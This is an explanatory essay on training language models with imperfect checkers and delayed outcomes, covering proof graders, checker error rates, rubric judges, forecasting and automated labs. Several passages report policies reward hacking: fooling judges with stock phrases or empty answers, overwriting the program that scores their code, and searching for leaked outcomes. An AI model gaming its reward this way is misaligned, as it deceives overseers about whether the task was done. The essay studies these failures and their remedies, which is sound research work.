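DeepSeek's model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, which matches the two gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the trained grader's verdicts. The model used a great deal of computing to get these results. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings before the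 first revision. It could then go through 16 rounds of revision, with 512 new proofs in each. The Putnam problems had also been public for almost a year, so its training text may have included solutions.

DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench tests proof writing. DeepSeek's model did better than DeepMind's own olympiad model on the 30 basic problems and was competitive with it on the 30 advanced ones, though DeepSeek's own experts marked the DeepSeek model's proofs.

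Unlike Lean's kernel, the grader can be wrong, even about a proof that passes all 64 readings. But it works on the problem as people wrote it, so nobody has to translate the statement into Lean and risk changing its meaning.

### Where a judge's advantage comes from

A judge that can't tell right responses from wrong ones gives only noise as a reward, and training doesn't always improve its accuracy. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, its accuracy barely changed. The policy trained with this judge scored 37.8%, slightly less than the 38.8% it reached when the judge was an untrained copy of the model. The same training made the 32-billion-parameter judge 10 points more accurate. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be considerably more capable than the policy.

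A judge can be worse than the policy at solving problems and still provide a useful reward. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the Integration Bee exam, to judge a model that scored 50%, and the trained model reached 67%. A judge can check an integral by differentiating it, which is routine, while finding the integral may take ingenuity. A judge may need to be stronger than the policy when the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again, as with many competition questions.

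Proofs are a favourable case because the text contains everything a judge needs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that in other kinds of reasoning, such as commonsense or ethical questions, a judge without a reference cannot tell an invented but plausible step from a valid one by reading the text alone. A patient's diagnosis raises the same difficulty because the judge would need test results that are not in the text.

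DeepSeek got its grader partly by investing in it. Earlier models judged proofs badly, and the company paid mathematicians to mark proofs and reports until a model could do it. But those mathematicians already agreed on what makes a proof valid and could find the faults by reading. Where experts disagree, or have to wait to see whether a plan works, their marks would be much less reliable for training a judge.

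## What happens to training when the checker is wrong?

Every checker makes some mistakes. One that errs one time in ten makes an evaluation slightly less accurate, but in training the policy can also learn to repeat whatever the checker wrongly rewards. How far spending can extend reinforcement learning into domains where answers are harder to check therefore depends on how accurate a checker remains during training, which its accuracy beforehand predicts poorly.

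### Two error rates and one number

A checker's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, a right response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is J. Since GRPO learns only from differences in reward, random errors multiply the learning signal by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the scale again but not the direction. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. If J is negative, the checker rewards wrong responses more than right ones.

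Cai and colleagues counted the errors of two checkers on one model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection.

| | Rule checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 52 (10.4%) | 81 (16.2%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 (0%) | 168 (33.6%) |
| Correct verdicts | 89.6% | 50.2% |
| J, if half the answers were right | about 0.79 | about 0.00 |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all 500 answers, so subtracting them from 1 gives the checkers' shares of correct verdicts, 0.90 and 0.50, rather than their J. To calculate J, we have to divide the 52 rejections by the number of right answers, and the 168 acceptances by the number of wrong ones. Cai and colleagues do not give those numbers, but the model scored 52% on this test before training, so an even split is a fair guess. With 250 right answers, the rule checker's J is 1 − 52/250,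 or 0.79, and the judge's is 1 − 81/250 − 168/250, or almost exactly zero. No other split raises the judge's J above 0.04. The judge's verdicts therefore contained almost no information about which answers were right, even though half of the verdicts were correct.

The rule checker also produced better training results. With its rewards, the model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 25.2% to 41.1%. With a model judge's rewards, it rose only to 29.6%, and a smaller Llama model's average fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. The judge may have contributed little even to the rise to 29.6%, because the first model is a Qwen model, and Qwen models have also improved when researchers gave them random rewards.

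### Errors that nobody can aim for

A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, not on the question or the wording. The policy therefore cannot learn to cause it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of such errors on GRPO mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, at a speed proportional to J, so a checker with a J of 0.5 should need about twice as many steps as a perfect one. At zero the policy drifts without improving, and below zero wrong answers take over. When they trained a model on programming tasks with artificial errors, it switched from learning to collapse at J = 0, as predicted. The kind of error also mattered somewhat. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey compares this work with 57 other studies, report that at a J of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors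 were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 without errors.

A model can learn even when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, making both error rates 40% and J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With all the rewards correct, it reached 75.9%, so a fifth of the signal produced about 95% of the gain. When the team reversed half of the rewards, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

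Other models were less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, so a slow learner may never catch up. Random errors can also lower scores in subjects outside the training. Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematics with artificial errors in the rewards, then tested it on school science questions. Its score fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the same training with correct rewards left it at 73.9%.

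Another experiment by Cai and colleagues shows how much the formula leaves out. They simulated a checker whose errors followed a pattern in the responses: it accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones. Its J is 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for unusual ones, so learning should only have slowed. Instead, the model's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

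### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems, and its checker accepts every right answer, plus any wrong answer that contains a certain stock phrase. At first the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers, so the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But a response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while the others average about 0.2, so each training step makes the phrase more common. Once the policy uses it every time, the checker accepts all wrong answers and J is 0. The checker's error rate rose without any change to the checker because that rate depends partly on the responses it receives.

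In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues built flaws of this sort into a checker for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6% of tasks when trained with a sound checker. When the checker also accepted anything containing a particular trigger word, the policy ended at 0.6%. With a different trigger, a common opening word, it stalled at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on the extra reward a trigger brought, multiplied by how often the untrained policy already produced it.

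Policies also learned to get around checkers that rejected correct answers. One checker rejected answers in English, so the policy switched to Chinese. Training again favored whatever earned reward, but the result was harmless because the answers still had to be right.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts these outcomes well. This doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, because their theory assumes random errors. Once the policy can influence the errors, J measured before training is a poor predictor of J a few hundred steps later.

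Egashira and colleagues planted flaws that were simpler than those in real checkers, but model judges have flaws of this type that nobody planted. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no solution, only a symbol or a generic opening. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%, and larger judges were not reliably safer. When the team used a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94% of the policy's outputs were just a stock opening phrase. Li and colleagues trained a policy against a judge without telling it about any weakness. In five of ten runs, training collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the judge accepted.

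Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Programs have exploitable flaws too. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that required a general rule, but their checker tested only whether each example received the right label. The models learned to list the labels one by one, and from about step 250 their real ability stopped improving while the reward kept rising. In another study, models could overwrite the program that scored their code. One small model ended up overwriting it in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

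Models do not always exploit a flawed checker. Zhang trained a model on programming tasks with tests so weak that they accepted many wrong programs. The training reward was 8.4 points too high, but the model's accuracy on new tasks was unaffected, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. This is plausibly because each weak test accepts a different wrong program, so training has no single habit to reinforce. That may be why models improved quickly at coding despite the faults in the existing tests used to train them.

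Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger policy might find subtler exploits, or it might exploit the checker less because it can earn the reward by doing the task correctly.

### How a rubric reward goes wrong

The idea that a reward can be optimized too far is older than RLVR. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied policies trained against a learned reward model. As training went on, the policy's score from that model kept rising, while its score on the measure the model was meant to imitate rose and then fell. Rubric rewards are also vulnerable to this over-optimization because a model grades the answers.

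*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from Scale AI, measured reward hacking criterion by criterion. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

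| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Best at step 200 (29.3%), then falling | Best at the end (31.6%) |

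By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it did not deserve. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. The judge made ordinary mistakes. It gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, accepted points that a response only implied, or accepted material that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often.

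A gap of nine points in agreement before training separated a run that got worse from one that was still improving when it ended. Other work found a similar boundary. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The small verifier that agreed with human labels 83% of the time and made a policy worse on problems with complex answers fits this range. The range is only a rough guide, since in one comparison a much more accurate answer checker added just 0.8 points over a rule checker.

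Using a better judge did not solve every problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

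The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. A policy can therefore earn most of the reward by adding material, and the added material contains more false claims. The judge then applies the rubric correctly and still rewards a worse answer. The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation, with one training run per condition and models doing all the judging. But Scale AI has a commercial interest in rubrics, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

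Using judges that reason before giving a verdict may only shift the problem to the judge that checks for hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with such judges learned to write in ways that also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers used to detect hacking, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. In mathematics, checking the output against an answer key would have revealed the problem immediately.

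### Remedies, and what they have been tested on

When a developer knows how often a checker errs, arithmetic can undo some of the harm. One correction that Cai and colleagues propose replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the checker that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, the formula counts an accepted response as 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one as −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Right responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction also makes the rewards noisier. When J is 0.04, the formula multiplies every difference between verdicts by 25, so a few lucky acceptances can outweigh the rest. GRPO's rescaling would also cancel the correction, so programmers have to apply the correction after that step.

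Cai and colleagues' other correction needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated during training by having a small model recheck a tenth of the rejected answers. With a real rule-based checker, it raised the average scores of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, scores reached about 31% or 32% with either correction, compared with 17.6% without one. Nobody has tested either correction against an error that the policy can learn to trigger, and the second failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes.

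*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a method, built for questions about images, that reduces the judge's role in rubric scoring. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the reference. The language model does not see the reference, because otherwise it might report the right value even when the response never gave it. About 61% of the criteria in the team's test set could be checked this way. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no reward.

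The team audited its scoring model on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Programs lowered the rate of false credit slightly, from 21.2% to 18.0% on responses designed to deceive and from 15.1% to 11.5% on responses that never gave a final answer. Because the audit took place outside training, it doesn't show whether a policy would find these tricks.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result | What remains |
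|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward for known error rates | Random and format-dependent errors | Gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points with a real rule checker | Untested on errors the policy can trigger |
| Second opinion on rejected answers | False negatives of rule checkers | Gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step | The second checker's own false positives are unreported |
| Retrain the judge on known tricks | False positives the policy had discovered | Prevented all eight collapses in the test | A new search found tricks that worked 9 to 31% of the time |
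| Use a trusted checker on some steps | Planted triggers | Every tenth step turned a stall into a delay; preventing collapse took every second step | The policy kept producing the trigger |
| Let programs check rubric criteria where possible | Constructed bad responses, outside training | Fewer false credits | 18% of deceptive responses still got credit |
| Stop training early | Over-generous rubric judges | Found a stopping point within 100 steps of the best one | Does not repair the judge or the rubric |

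The stopping rule in the last row comes from the Scale AI study. The team has the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measures the probability the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as long as training teaches the policy to meet the rubric. With the weak judge, it peaked in the middle of training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still climbing. A developer can therefore detect the turning point without paying for a panel.

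According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. None has shown that a single remedy handles random errors, fixed patterns of error and exploitable flaws.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

Programs can be unsafe as rewards, as the logic puzzles, the overwritten scoring program, and the weak specifications that provers satisfied without doing the task all show. Yet a strong model judge marked medical rubrics for a whole training run, and the share of undeserved credit did not grow. Hard and soft checkers both reward some wrong responses, and the harm depends on whether the policy can find those responses and repeat them.

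Programs and judge models still differ in degree in two important ways. Wording cannot affect a program that only compares a number with an answer key, but any phrase might change a judge model's score. Fixes to code also last longer. One automatic procedure closed the loopholes in 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, whereas retraining a judge model on known tricks left it vulnerable to new ones.

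The closest thing to a difference in kind between domains is whether researchers can notice that the checker is wrong. In mathematics and code, they could see that the reward had diverged from the truth because they had an independent measure of the truth. For a medical answer or a piece of fiction, they had only other judges, which may miss the same errors. The difference is not absolute, since researchers could pay a panel of physicians to grade a sample of responses during training.

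Developers can therefore extend reinforcement learning into domains where answers are harder to check by spending more, partly because a stronger, more expensive judge can keep training useful for longer. In the medical experiment, the stronger judge did so well past the point where the weaker one had begun to do harm. But it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote down, and a policy that exploits the omission still scores well on the rubric.

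## What if the right answer arrives late or needs an experiment?

Whether a new drug prevents heart attacks is a question of fact that a long enough trial will usually answer, without a rubric or a model judge. But when a language model proposes the drug, no program can look up the answer, so developers have to wait for it or find a substitute. They have the same problem with forecasts, laboratory experiments, business plans and new laws, though not always for the same reason.

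| Obstacle | Example | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A trial that counts heart attacks over five years | Little, unless an earlier measurement can stand in for the result |
| Cost per trial | A biology experiment that uses up materials and machine time | A great deal, through robots and standard procedures |
| Noise and unclear credit | Sales rise after a company cuts prices and changes its advertising | Much against noise, through more cases and control groups; less when many causes act together |
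| No repeat under the same conditions | An election, a merger, a national tax reform | Almost nothing beyond studying similar cases |

Delay and cost often occur together but need different remedies. A test that takes an hour and costs $1,000 is a problem only for a laboratory that can't afford it. Finding out whether a new kind of nursery school helps children get jobs as adults may be cheap per child, but it takes about twenty years.

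It can be unclear what deserves credit for a result even when the result is exact. If a company lowers its price and runs new advertising, the sales figure doesn't show which change deserves the reward. The company can pay to separate the two by trying them on randomly chosen groups of customers. A central bank that raises interest rates has no second economy for comparison, and it can't repeat the same month with a different rate.

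### How many rounds fit into a year

Each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so it has to wait for the previous step's results. This is why Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable includes speed. A one-minute test allows about 525,600 rounds a year, a one-week laboratory assay allows 52, and a five-year trial allows one every five years.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a forecasting model for 33 steps in *Do Your Own Research* (2026). The table shows how long each run would take if every step had to wait for fresh results.

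| Time to a result | Rounds per year | Wait for 33 steps | Wait for 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 525,600 | 33 minutes | About a week |
| One week | 52 | About 8 months | 200 years |
| Five years | 0.2 | 165 years | 52,000 years |

Developers can save some time by letting slow attempts finish while training continues. Kourabi and Patel report that this can double the number of updates in a given period. Even so, the longer run would still take a century with weekly assays.

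Running many trials in parallel reduces noise, since four times as many trials halve the random error in their average. But trials run at the same time can't build on each other's results. Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 1,000 temperatures is the lowest at which a reaction works, and knows that it also works at every higher one. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result halves it, and she needs about 10 tests, one after another. With only two rounds of simultaneous tests, she needs about 62 tests in total, and with one round about 1,000. She can spend money on more tests to save rounds, but this soon becomes absurdly expensive. For a million temperatures, she would need about 20 tests one after another or a million at once.

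The chemist can list the temperatures in advance, but a policy in training can't plan all its attempts that way, because the later ones depend on what it has learned from the earlier ones. A thousand simultaneous attempts give a better estimate of how to change the weights, but GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy. And a thousand forecasts of the same election don't average out the luck in the result, because a single outcome scores them all.

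### Training forecasters on the recent past

In forecasting, developers avoid most of the wait by asking a language model about events that happened after the date of its latest training text. The model has to predict the outcome, but the developer can look it up. *OpenForecaster*, a guide to training such models, explains that waiting for events that are truly in the future would delay every useful signal by at least weeks. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this kind of training as an extension of RLVR beyond tasks that a program can check immediately.

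Prediction markets supply many of the questions. On Polymarket, people bet on whether an event will happen by a certain date, and the site records the rules, the prices and the outcome. Like competition answer keys, these records existed before anyone trained a language model on them.

The usual reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the model gives an event a probability $p$ and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, the reward is $1 - (p - y)^2$. For an event whose true probability is $q$, the average penalty is

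$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so honest forecasts get the lowest penalty on average. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who always says 50% has 0.25. Yet three times in ten the event does not happen, and the worse forecaster gets the better score. The better forecaster's lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 such independent events. Grading a mathematics problem against a correct answer key does not involve this kind of noise.

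Even so, training on past events has improved forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an early demonstration, used 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models. The gain was about 7 points with prepared research and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. However, Mantic's test questions came from spring 2025, while its training questions ran to December 2025. Later questions can reveal earlier events, so some of the gain may come from hindsight.

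In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more training tasks from each event by having their model search a dated news archive and make forecasts on several dates before the outcome. This gave them 3,965 tasks from 1,028 events. Training lowered the model's average penalty from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. Training on only one date per event gave a penalty of 0.668, and the extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

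Ye and colleagues tested where the gain came from by giving the same articles to the model before and after training. The trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. When they kept the forecasting model the same and changed only which model chose the articles, the trained model's choices improved the forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016. So training mostly taught the model to turn evidence into probabilities, and only slightly improved its searches.

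Ye and colleagues also removed a step from GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the policy's forecasts vary between 78% and 82%. If the event happens, the rewards for those two forecasts differ by 0.016. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.064, four times as much. Since the event is four times as likely to happen as not, the two effects balance, and the forecasts stay near 80%. Dividing by the spread makes both differences equally large, so the more common outcome has more influence and the forecasts drift towards certainty. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then behaves as if the chance were 94%. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse while hardly changing how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. Mantic also left out the division.

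Afifi and colleagues went further than Mantic by letting the model search the live web during training. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions, using each once with eight attempts, and tested it on 265 questions that were settled after all the training questions. They report that it finished ahead of every leading model they tested, but it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), and that difference is too small to rank two models on 265 questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. The model improved more clearly in other ways, as its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies better and it answered nearly every question instead of 79% of them.

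The bettors scored much better, at 0.189. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the market price, none reliably improved on it. Market prices also beat Ye and colleagues' trained model. These results show how much of the available information the models still miss. They don't show that training has reached a limit, because bettors may know things that the models didn't find.

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions about past events, but this works only for short-range forecasts. A five-year forecast can be used this way only if its outcome is already known and the model's training text ends at least five years ago. A newer model's training text would include the answer, and a model that old would be much weaker. Past questions also become unusable as newer models are trained on text that covers some of the events.

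A more basic limit is that training on past outcomes can't directly reward a choice that nobody made. If a company raised its prices last year, its records can't show what would have happened if it had lowered them. Forecasts usually avoid this problem because the forecaster doesn't affect the event, so the same outcome can score any forecast. Training on past outcomes can therefore teach a model to predict what companies and governments will do and what will follow.

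### Leaked outcomes

A model that trains on past events can find the answer instead of forecasting it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search engine's date filter prevents this. They took 393 settled questions and limited Google searches to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

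Many pages had changed since their official date. One database of missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. There was nothing wrong in the text of an article from 2016, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023.

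To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model that read only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.242, no better than with no pages. With the pages that leaked most, its score improved to 0.108. Such leaks make a forecaster look far better than it is in an evaluation, and they do more harm in training, because training then rewards searches that bring up leaked answers, which is reward hacking.

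Developers can block leaks, but it takes extra work. Afifi and colleagues excluded betting sites, removed results with late dates and had another model inspect every remaining page. Ye and colleagues searched a stored news archive instead of the live web. *Curating the Future* did the same, and also found that training on questions generated from news made a model worse until its developers filtered the questions carefully.

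Even when the web is filtered, a model may recall the outcome of any question settled before its training text ends, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists write less about it afterwards, so a program that generates questions from news will rarely produce one about its later results. If there is a question about the company's 2025 results, the company probably survived.

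### Simulators and surrogate measures

In other fields, developers can replace a slow result with a faster one. A simulator calculates what an experiment would probably show. A surrogate measure is an early result that stands in for the one that matters. For example, researchers could measure blood pressure after three months instead of counting heart attacks after five years, which would let them complete 20 rounds in the time of one.

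The value of such a substitute depends on how well it predicts the real result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a September 2026 preprint by Reddy and Karmakar, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a researcher scores many candidates with the substitute and keeps the best one. If the substitute's scores and the real results follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected improvement in the real result is $\rho$ times what a perfect measure would give, so a correlation of 0.5 gives half the improvement.

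Their own tests show that this rule is unreliable outside the ideal case and that, as with model judges, average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a substitute will work. A simple predictor of program quality with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered 32% of the possible benefit when choosing among 4,096 small programs, because its errors followed patterns. A model judge with a correlation of 0.12 delivered 74% when choosing among 32 candidates, because it was good at recognising the best ones, though its scores were otherwise poor.

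In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) say that learned simulators shift the work of checking rather than remove it. A model that imitates a weather simulation may confidently predict a state that breaks a law of physics. A model of the forces between atoms may fail on a material unlike those in its training data. Someone still has to decide when to distrust the quick answer and get the slow one, and Ding and colleagues say that researchers have no standard procedure for this.

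Someone also has to wait for real outcomes before anyone can trust a surrogate. Doctors can use blood pressure as an early sign only because earlier researchers followed patients until some had heart attacks. That evidence may not cover a drug that works in a new way, since the drug may lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. The problem is worse for a national economy, because economists can't test their simulators by running the same economy twice.

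### Laboratories that return results to a model

Automation can help directly when the obstacle is cost. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. At $500 per experiment, 16 attempts at one question would cost $8,000, and the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost about $2.7 billion.

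Several companies are trying to lower the cost of experiments. The start-up Periodic Labs is building a large laboratory whose experiments would provide rewards for a model. The model first tests its ideas in increasingly accurate simulators, and only the promising ideas reach the laboratory. Another start-up, Medra, plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and wants to sell the data to AI companies. Companies that run their own experiments also know exactly what went into each test, whereas published papers often report different results for the same measurement.

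Robots can't make a reaction or a cell culture finish much sooner, though. Suppose 300 robots work day and night on six-hour experiments. They would complete 1,460 rounds a year, or 438,000 experiments, and take about 12 years to match R1-Zero's number of attempts. A method that learned from far fewer attempts could make this practical. But many biology experiments take days, so the model would receive few rewards for a lot of work. Kourabi and Patel suggest rewarding intermediate steps with rubrics, which would bring back the weaknesses of rubrics.

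Automated laboratories already work well as tools for search. Ding and colleagues describe one, built by MacLeod and colleagues, that makes thin films of the kind that carry charge in electronic devices. A robot mixes and processes a film, an instrument measures it, and a program chooses the next recipe. If the program predicted a good film but the measurement shows otherwise, the measurement overrides the prediction. A later version found processing conditions that nobody had tried.

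OpenAI has connected GPT-5 to a similar loop in biology, where the model proposed changes to a procedure, received the results and tried again without human help. A model can use results to plan its next experiment without any change to its weights. These laboratories are therefore evidence that models can use experimental feedback to search for solutions, but weaker evidence that developers can use it to train models with reinforcement learning.

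Physical checks also verify less than they seem to. An instrument can show that a film conducts well, but not why. Even the reading may need interpretation. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new compounds, but others later questioned how the lab had identified them.

### A predictor that real outcomes correct

Reddy and Karmakar propose to combine fast and slow feedback. A learned predictor would score the model's claims immediately so that training could continue, and the predictor would be corrected as real outcomes arrived. In the full proposal, the model would write its reasoning as claims with probabilities attached, which would eventually be checked against real outcomes.

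Reddy and Karmakar tested the central mechanism on a small scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks for 400 steps with GRPO. The predictor was a simple statistical formula based on surface features of the code. In one run it stayed fixed. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the recent attempts, using a model judge's opinion in one run and the results of running the tests in the other. In the last run, every reward came from running the tests.

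| Reward in training | Final reward that the policy received | Final score from running the tests | Best score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Predictor refitted on a judge's opinions | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Predictor refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every attempt | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed predictor, the policy ended up writing very short, useless programs that the predictor scored highly. Correcting the predictor on a tenth of the attempts achieved 86% of the final score from full testing. The judge's corrections helped less, probably because its scores were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

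This promising result rests on one run per method, all on a single Apple M1 computer. Even the run with real tests finished far below its best score, so the training was unstable, and a repeat might not reproduce the gap between 0.288 and 0.397. The predictor was also deliberately weak, which made the damage easier to see.

Reddy and Karmakar wrote down their predictions in advance, and several failed. In a larger test on generated programs, three of ten failed. One of these was that a weak predictor would choose worse programs as it selected from more candidates, but its choices only stopped improving. They report that six passed, but their table lists five passes, one partial success and one test that they later judged invalid.

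Two other failures matter more for slow domains, where real outcomes are scarce. In the generated tasks, checking the programs that the predictor ranked highest was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones. On real code this advantage disappeared, and 720 random checks produced a slightly better predictor than 720 targeted ones. The planned warning signal, the predictor's error on newly checked attempts, also failed. It was supposed to rise and fall with the amount of reward hacking, with a correlation of at least 0.5, but the correlation was 0.06. A developer would depend on such a warning while waiting months for outcomes.

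None of the training runs included a real delay, because the computer could run the tests immediately. With the fixed predictor, the policy collapsed within 400 steps. If outcomes took a year, they would arrive long after such a collapse and would come from attempts by a policy that no longer existed. Developers could slow training down to wait for the outcomes, but then the delay would hold up training again.

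### Ordering the domains

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels, based on whether passing a check means that the claim is true and how hard it is to pass without being right. Formal proof ranks highest, followed by tests that a program can run, physical measurements and simulators, cited sources, learned or proxy rewards, human experts, weak signals such as agreement between AI agents, and finally the model's own opinion.

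The ladder leaves out speed and cost. An hour-long measurement of a film and a five-year count of heart attacks can both be physical checks, but only the first is practical for training. The table therefore adds the waiting time for each check. Ding and colleagues didn't rank forecasting, business or public policy in their survey, so the rankings of those fields here are based on their criteria.

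| Domain | Best check and its rung | Typical wait | What money can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chemistry and materials | Measurement of a sample (third) | Hours to days | The time a reaction takes |
| Short-range forecasting | Settled outcome (about third) | Weeks to months, or none for past events | Luck, and the limited supply of events |
| Medicine | Trial result (third); before the trial, only the evidence cited or an expert's view | Often years | The time a disease takes |
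| Business strategy | Exact sales or profits, but expert judgement about their cause (sixth) | Months to years | The missing result of the other choice |
| Public policy | Mostly expert judgement about the cause (sixth) | Years to decades | The same, and usually only one country to test |

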